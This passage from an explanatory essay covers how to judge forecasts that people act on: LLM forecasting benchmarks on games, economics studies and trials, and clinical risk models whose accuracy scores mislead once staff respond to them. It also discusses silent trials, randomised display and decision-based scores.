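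Ordinary forecasting skill did not reliably predict these abilities. GLM-5.3 ranked first at forecasting quantities such as city counts but eighth at predicting the direction of effects. In a separate test, models advised an AI player on its plans. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved the player's results, while advice from Kimi K3 seemed to make them worse, although Kimi K3 was the better ordinary forecaster.

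### How far a game can stand in for society

The game shares some of the difficulties of real forecasting. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same simulated worlds as Lee and colleagues, lists long horizons, incomplete information and sudden shocks such as conquest. But the computer players follow fixed rules and don't read the forecasts, so predicting the collapse of a Freeciv civilisation can't change how it behaves. Li and colleagues had to modify the game because several of the players' personality traits had little or no effect on their behaviour. Both teams warn against reading too much into the results, and Li and colleagues state that a good score doesn't validate policy advice for human societies.

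A bad score is also hard to generalize, because models have read far more about taxes and epidemics than about Freeciv. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score for predicting effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13. Some of the failure therefore came from not knowing the game.

### Studies that models may already know

Economists have measured the effects of many real policies, so another approach is to ask models about published results. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 such studies, with five ways of asking and ten repetitions of each. Overall, 79.6% of the answers were right. On the harder questions, where a model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, accuracy was 69.3%, ranging from 51.7% for GPT-4.1 to 94.3% for GPT-5.2. The 14 yes-or-no questions were too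 easy to reveal much, since "no" was correct for at least 13 of them.

The models did badly on some surprising findings. A famous study found that fining parents for collecting their children late from day care made them late more often, and the models got this right only 39% of the time. Mentioning an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect also cut accuracy on the harder questions to 34%, from 72% when the question was asked plainly. A minister who mentions a favourite theory while asking for advice might therefore get a forecast that agrees with it.

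The main weakness of this test is that the studies were chosen partly because models had probably seen them in training, so a model may answer correctly by remembering the result. The evaluation found no link between accuracy and how often a paper had been cited, and presents this as evidence against simple recall, but all 40 papers were prominent. In *EconCausal* (2025), a model receives one study's finding and must predict the direction of the effect in another setting, which makes recall less useful. The answers still come from published research, though, and a government can't judge from the direction alone whether a policy is worth its cost.

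### Trials whose results came later

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoids most of the recall problem. Researchers often register a trial publicly before they run it, describing the treatment and what they will measure. Vivalt gave these descriptions to models without internet access and compared their forecasts with results first released after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomised experiments. These experiments assign the treatment at random, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates what the treatment caused.

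Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was asked 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on an IQ scale.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Here, unlike in Freeciv, a model's forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%, and the models made larger errors where they had given wider ranges.

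This is much better evidence of causal knowledge than a good record on conditional pairs, and FutureSearch could test its decision forecasts the same way. But leaks are still possible, although Vivalt excluded papers with earlier public results, and the models still beat the average-effect benchmark after she removed the papers they had predicted best. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the registrations made it into the main sample, mostly because the papers didn't report a matching result, and well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast.

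Trials can test only some kinds of decisions, and this is the bigger limit for forecasts that people act on. The participants never saw the AI's forecasts, and most trials treat some people while the rest of society carries on as before. A national lockdown changes the whole society at once, and there is no identical country without a lockdown to serve as the control group.

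## How should a clinical AI predictor be judged once staff act on it?

A hospital's risk model makes thousands of similar forecasts a year, so the hospital can show some to staff and hide others. This is worth doing because, once staff act on the forecasts, the model's measured accuracy may fall when it helps patients and rise when it harms them.

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of a dangerous complication for 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and a 5% risk for the other 900. Both numbers are correct for patients who get no extra treatment. Staff then give the 100 high-risk patients extra treatment, which halves their risk.

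| | Staff ignore the model | Staff treat the flagged patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complications among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Average Brier score | 0.067 | 0.063 |

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have the complication from those who don't. It is the chance that the model gave a random patient with the complication a higher risk than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

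The model has helped to prevent 20 complications, but it now looks badly calibrated, because only 20% of the patients it gave a 40% risk had a complication. Its AUC has also fallen. Its Brier score has improved slightly, but only because a 20% risk is easier to predict than a 40% risk.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described predictive models that staff act on as victims of their own success, because the model learned from patients whose treatment didn't depend on it, and effective treatment makes its predictions out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the same reason.

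Retraining the model on the new data can undo the benefit. The retrained model would forecast a 20% risk for the same kind of patient. If staff treat only patients with a forecast above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and the 20 complications would return. The next retraining would bring the forecast back to 40%, and it would keep alternating between the two values, as under the lockdown rule.

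### A harmful model that looks accurate

The reverse can happen when doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with better forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

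Here are some invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and both scores improve. A calibration check would show a problem, since the model forecast 40% survival for the second group and 20% survived. But the gap is the same size as in the first example, where the model helped, so a hospital can't tell from the check whether the model helped or harmed patients.

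*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates how retraining can make this worse. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies, so the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.008. The next version of the model is trained on the deaths of transplant patients who never got ECMO, and its survival forecasts for such patients are even lower.

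### What a change in accuracy can tell a hospital

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when these reversals occur, in a deliberately simple setting. There is one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as whether the tumour grows fast. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this splits the patients into a treated and an untreated group. The mix of patients stays the same.

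Under these conditions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so any change in the AUC comes from that group's outcomes. The AUC rises if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and falls if treatment makes it less likely in both. A hospital that starts giving high-risk patients a treatment that works in both groups should therefore expect its model's AUC to fall.

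The meaning of a change depends on what doctors did before:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The 1,000 patients belong in the first row and the radiotherapy patients in the last. The model's accuracy on old records does not affect any of this. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even when no treatment effects were extreme.

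Few hospitals could rely on the table, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and a new drug or a change in admissions can also affect the AUC. The researchers recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model may have done harm, when a hospital has introduced the model without a proper evaluation.

Their second result is that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

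"Useless" is slightly too strong. If a model led doctors to stop giving radiotherapy to patients who wouldn't live longer with it, the survival forecasts would stay calibrated and the patients would avoid the side effects. But the result is a serious problem for the usual practice of monitoring a model by checking that it stays accurate. van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that guidance from the US and European medicines regulators concentrates on this kind of monitoring.

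A poor score after deployment is just as ambiguous. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff in hundreds of American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an outside test at a large academic centre gave it an AUC of 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUC like this could partly reflect benefit, if staff acted on the alerts. But the benefit would have to be large. Staff would have had to prevent half of the sepsis in flagged patients for a model that caught half of all cases to appear to miss two-thirds. Doctors mostly treat sepsis after it has begun, and those patients still count as cases, so a weak model is the more likely explanation.

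### Hiding the forecasts

One way to measure accuracy without this interference is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a trial in Britain's National Health Service. The AI system analysed real X-rays in "shadow mode", and researchers later reviewed its results and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

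A silent trial shows how well a model predicts what happens under current care. Hidden-forecast benchmarks test probabilities in the same sense. A silent trial is the right test for catching a model that works on old records but fails on this year's patients. Silent trials are still not standardised. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure.

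A model can perform perfectly in a silent trial and still be dangerous if its forecasts depend on the treatment that staff will reconsider. A well-known model of pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. The developers wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. A silent trial would have confirmed the asthma forecasts because doctors would have continued the intensive care. The forecasts would have failed only when doctors began to send those patients home.

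### Showing the forecasts at random

A hospital can test whether a model helps by showing the model's forecasts to a randomly chosen group of staff and not to the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy. They recommend randomising caregivers instead of patients. A doctor who sees forecasts for half of their patients may start treating the other half differently too, which would hide part of the effect.

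Suppose that the hospital in the first example runs such a trial with 1,000 patients in each half, and that doctors who can't see the forecasts give no extra treatment. Among the 100 flagged patients in each half, about 40 have a complication when the forecast is hidden and about 20 when it is shown. Measuring both the forecast's accuracy and its effect takes two comparisons. Comparing forecasts with outcomes in the hidden half shows that the 40% forecast was accurate, and comparing outcomes between the halves shows that displaying it prevented about 20 complications.

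The evaluator should record who was flagged in both halves. Among flagged patients, the expected difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Among all patients, the expected totals are 85 complications against 65, a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. A real trial would need more patients than this, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results.

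A trial of this kind tested CONCERN, a system that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, randomised 74 units in two American health systems to use its warnings or continue with usual care. Over a year and 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in the units with the warnings, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely.

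This is far better evidence for using the system than any AUC. The extra transfers also show how accuracy can mislead. They may be part of how the warnings saved lives, if staff moved patients sooner. But an evaluator who counted transfers as deterioration could have found that the warnings were correct more often where staff saw them.

A trial like this measures the combined effect of the forecasts and the staff's response, so it can't separate the effect of an accurate forecast from that of a useful reminder to check on someone. Like any test with hidden forecasts, it also can't measure the untreated risk of patients whom doctors would treat anyway.

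Randomised trials are expensive. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and estimates from past records to choose which model to test in one.

### Estimating risk under a stated treatment

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient would ideally know the patient's risk both with and without the treatment, but most models supply neither. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) explain that the usual methods train models on records in which doctors had already treated some patients, for reasons that may not be available to the model.

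Adding treatment to the model's inputs isn't enough to solve this. A New Zealand model called PREDICT, based on more than 400,000 people, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives 15%. Changing only the medication answer to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. The difference probably arises because doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and isn't among the model's inputs. The lower estimate is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking her medication.

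Leaving treatment out can also make predictions misleading. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for people in its data who started taking statins later. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins, which the patient has not yet started.

van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment each forecast assumes, and to estimate the risk under that treatment. Evaluators can check such a forecast after deployment, if they know enough about how staff chose whom to treat. Suppose that half of the 100 flagged patients are frail, with a 60% risk if untreated, and half are robust, with a 20% risk. The average is 40%, as the model says. Staff treat 45 of the frail patients and 25 of the robust ones.

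| Untreated patients | Number | Complications | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frail | 5 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Robust | 25 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 8 | | 100 | 40 |

The raw complication rate among untreated patients, 8 of 30 or 27%, makes the model look too pessimistic because staff treated most of the frail patients. Only one in ten frail patients went untreated, so each of the five who did is counted as ten. Half of the robust patients went untreated, so each of those is counted as two. With these weights, the untreated risk is 40%, which matches the forecast.

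The calculation works only if the records show who was frail. If they don't, the evaluator gets 27% and has no sign that anything is wrong. More generally, the records must contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an assumption statisticians call "no unmeasured confounding". Nobody can confirm this from the records themselves. The method also fails if staff treat every frail patient, because there are then no untreated frail patients to weight.

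Randomised trials of the treatment avoid the confounding, but van Geloven and colleagues note that such trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees. Van Geloven and colleagues also require the model to use only what doctors know at the moment of the decision, and to count outcomes from then on.

### Scoring the decision instead of the number

All of these designs except randomised display measure accuracy, but hospitals buy models to make better decisions. Some scores measure the quality of the decisions a forecast would lead to.

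The best known in medicine is net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It counts the patients whom the model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it flags unnecessarily:

net benefit = (correct flags / patients) − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t),

where t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If t is 20%, four unnecessary treatments are as bad as one missed patient. When staff ignore the model in the first example, it has 40 correct flags and 60 false alarms among 1,000 patients, so its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.015 = 0.025.

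Once staff treat the flagged patients, 20 flags appear correct and 80 appear to be false alarms, and the measured net benefit is zero even though the model has prevented 20 complications. Judging decisions therefore doesn't remove the problem if the evaluator still uses outcomes that those decisions have changed. The evaluator has to calculate the score from a silent trial or from estimates of untreated risk.

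Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, apply the same idea to epidemics. A health authority has K units of something scarce, such as ventilators, to divide among several regions. The evaluator works out the division that would leave the least unmet need if the forecast were right, which is the one that gives every region the same forecast chance of running short. When the real need is known, the score is

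unmet need under that division − max(0, total need − K).

The second term is the shortage that even perfect foresight couldn't have avoided, so the best score is zero.

In an example adapted from the paper, the forecasts average 100 patients in one region and 400 in another, and the best division of 1,000 ventilators is 200 and 800. The regions turn out to have 100 and 1,000 patients who need one, so the second region is 200 short. A shortage of 100 was unavoidable because 1,100 patients needed 1,000 ventilators, and the score is the remaining 100. If both forecasts had been twice as high, the division and the score would have been the same. The rule rewards a forecaster for knowing where the need will be greatest, whether or not the total is right.

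Gerding and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of US hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave, made two weeks ahead, with an imaginary stock of 15,000 units. These are averages over 13 weeks, and lower is better for both scores:

| Basis for the division | Allocation score | Weighted interval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Forecast Hub's main ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Each state's population, with no forecast | 464 | none |
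| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, another ensemble | 526 | 67 |
| A baseline that assumes no change | 594 | 93 |

The two scores ranked most models similarly, but the model with the best weighted interval score came only fourth among the forecasters on allocation. Rankings could differ more in a single week. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best interval score had the third-worst allocation score of ten, because following its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and too little to Florida and California. Over the whole period, no individual model did better than dividing the stock by population, which is more useful for a health official to know than any of the interval scores.

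The comparison is an illustration rather than a fair contest, since the teams didn't know they would be scored this way. The rule also assumes that how resources are divided doesn't affect how many people fall ill, so Gerding and colleagues restrict it to resources such as beds and ventilators and exclude vaccines. It therefore measures how useful a forecast is to people who act on it, but only when their actions don't change the quantity being forecast.

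### Does rewarding good results reward exaggeration?

If patient outcomes are what matter, an evaluator could skip these hypothetical decisions and score each model by those outcomes, as in payment by results. But a model could then earn a better score by overstating risk so that staff treat more patients. For example, staff might treat half of the flagged patients when the screen shows the correct 40%, but all of them when it shows 80%.

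| Risk shown | Patients treated | Complications among the 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 |

The false forecast prevents ten more complications. Overestimates had the same attraction in the epidemic simulation, where they lowered the peak.

The table leaves out the harms of exaggeration. A patient who accepts a treatment with serious side effects because of a predicted 80% risk might have refused it at 40%. If the treatment is scarce, other patients may lose it to those whose risks the model exaggerated. Staff who discover the exaggeration may also discount every warning, including those from models that don't exaggerate.

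It is better to report accuracy and benefit separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, calls them "distinct evidentiary questions", and Boeken and colleagues likewise distinguish a correct forecast from one that serves its user's interests. In a trial that randomizes whether staff see the forecast, the exaggerating model would do well on benefit but poorly on accuracy, because only 40% of the patients it gave an 80% risk would have a complication when staff couldn't see the forecast.

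The hospital can also get the benefit without the false number. If every patient at 40% should have the treatment, it can show 40% and adopt a rule that staff treat anyone above 30%. That would prevent the same ten complications, and patients would still know their real risk. This reply is weaker outside a hospital, because the public has no protocol for responding to an epidemic forecast.

Separate reports of a model's accuracy and its effect on patients can disagree, and then the choice depends on what the hospital is deciding. The hospital should stop using the radiotherapy model to ration treatment, however high its AUC, because patients die sooner when it is used that way. If a model helps patients but shows the wrong risks, the hospital has reason to keep the treatment rule and correct the risks it shows.

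The benefit measured in one hospital depends on how its staff respond to the alerts and what treatment they can offer, so another hospital whose staff ignore the alerts can't expect the same reduction in deaths. An estimate of untreated risk doesn't depend on the staff's response, but it still needs checking on the new hospital's own patients.
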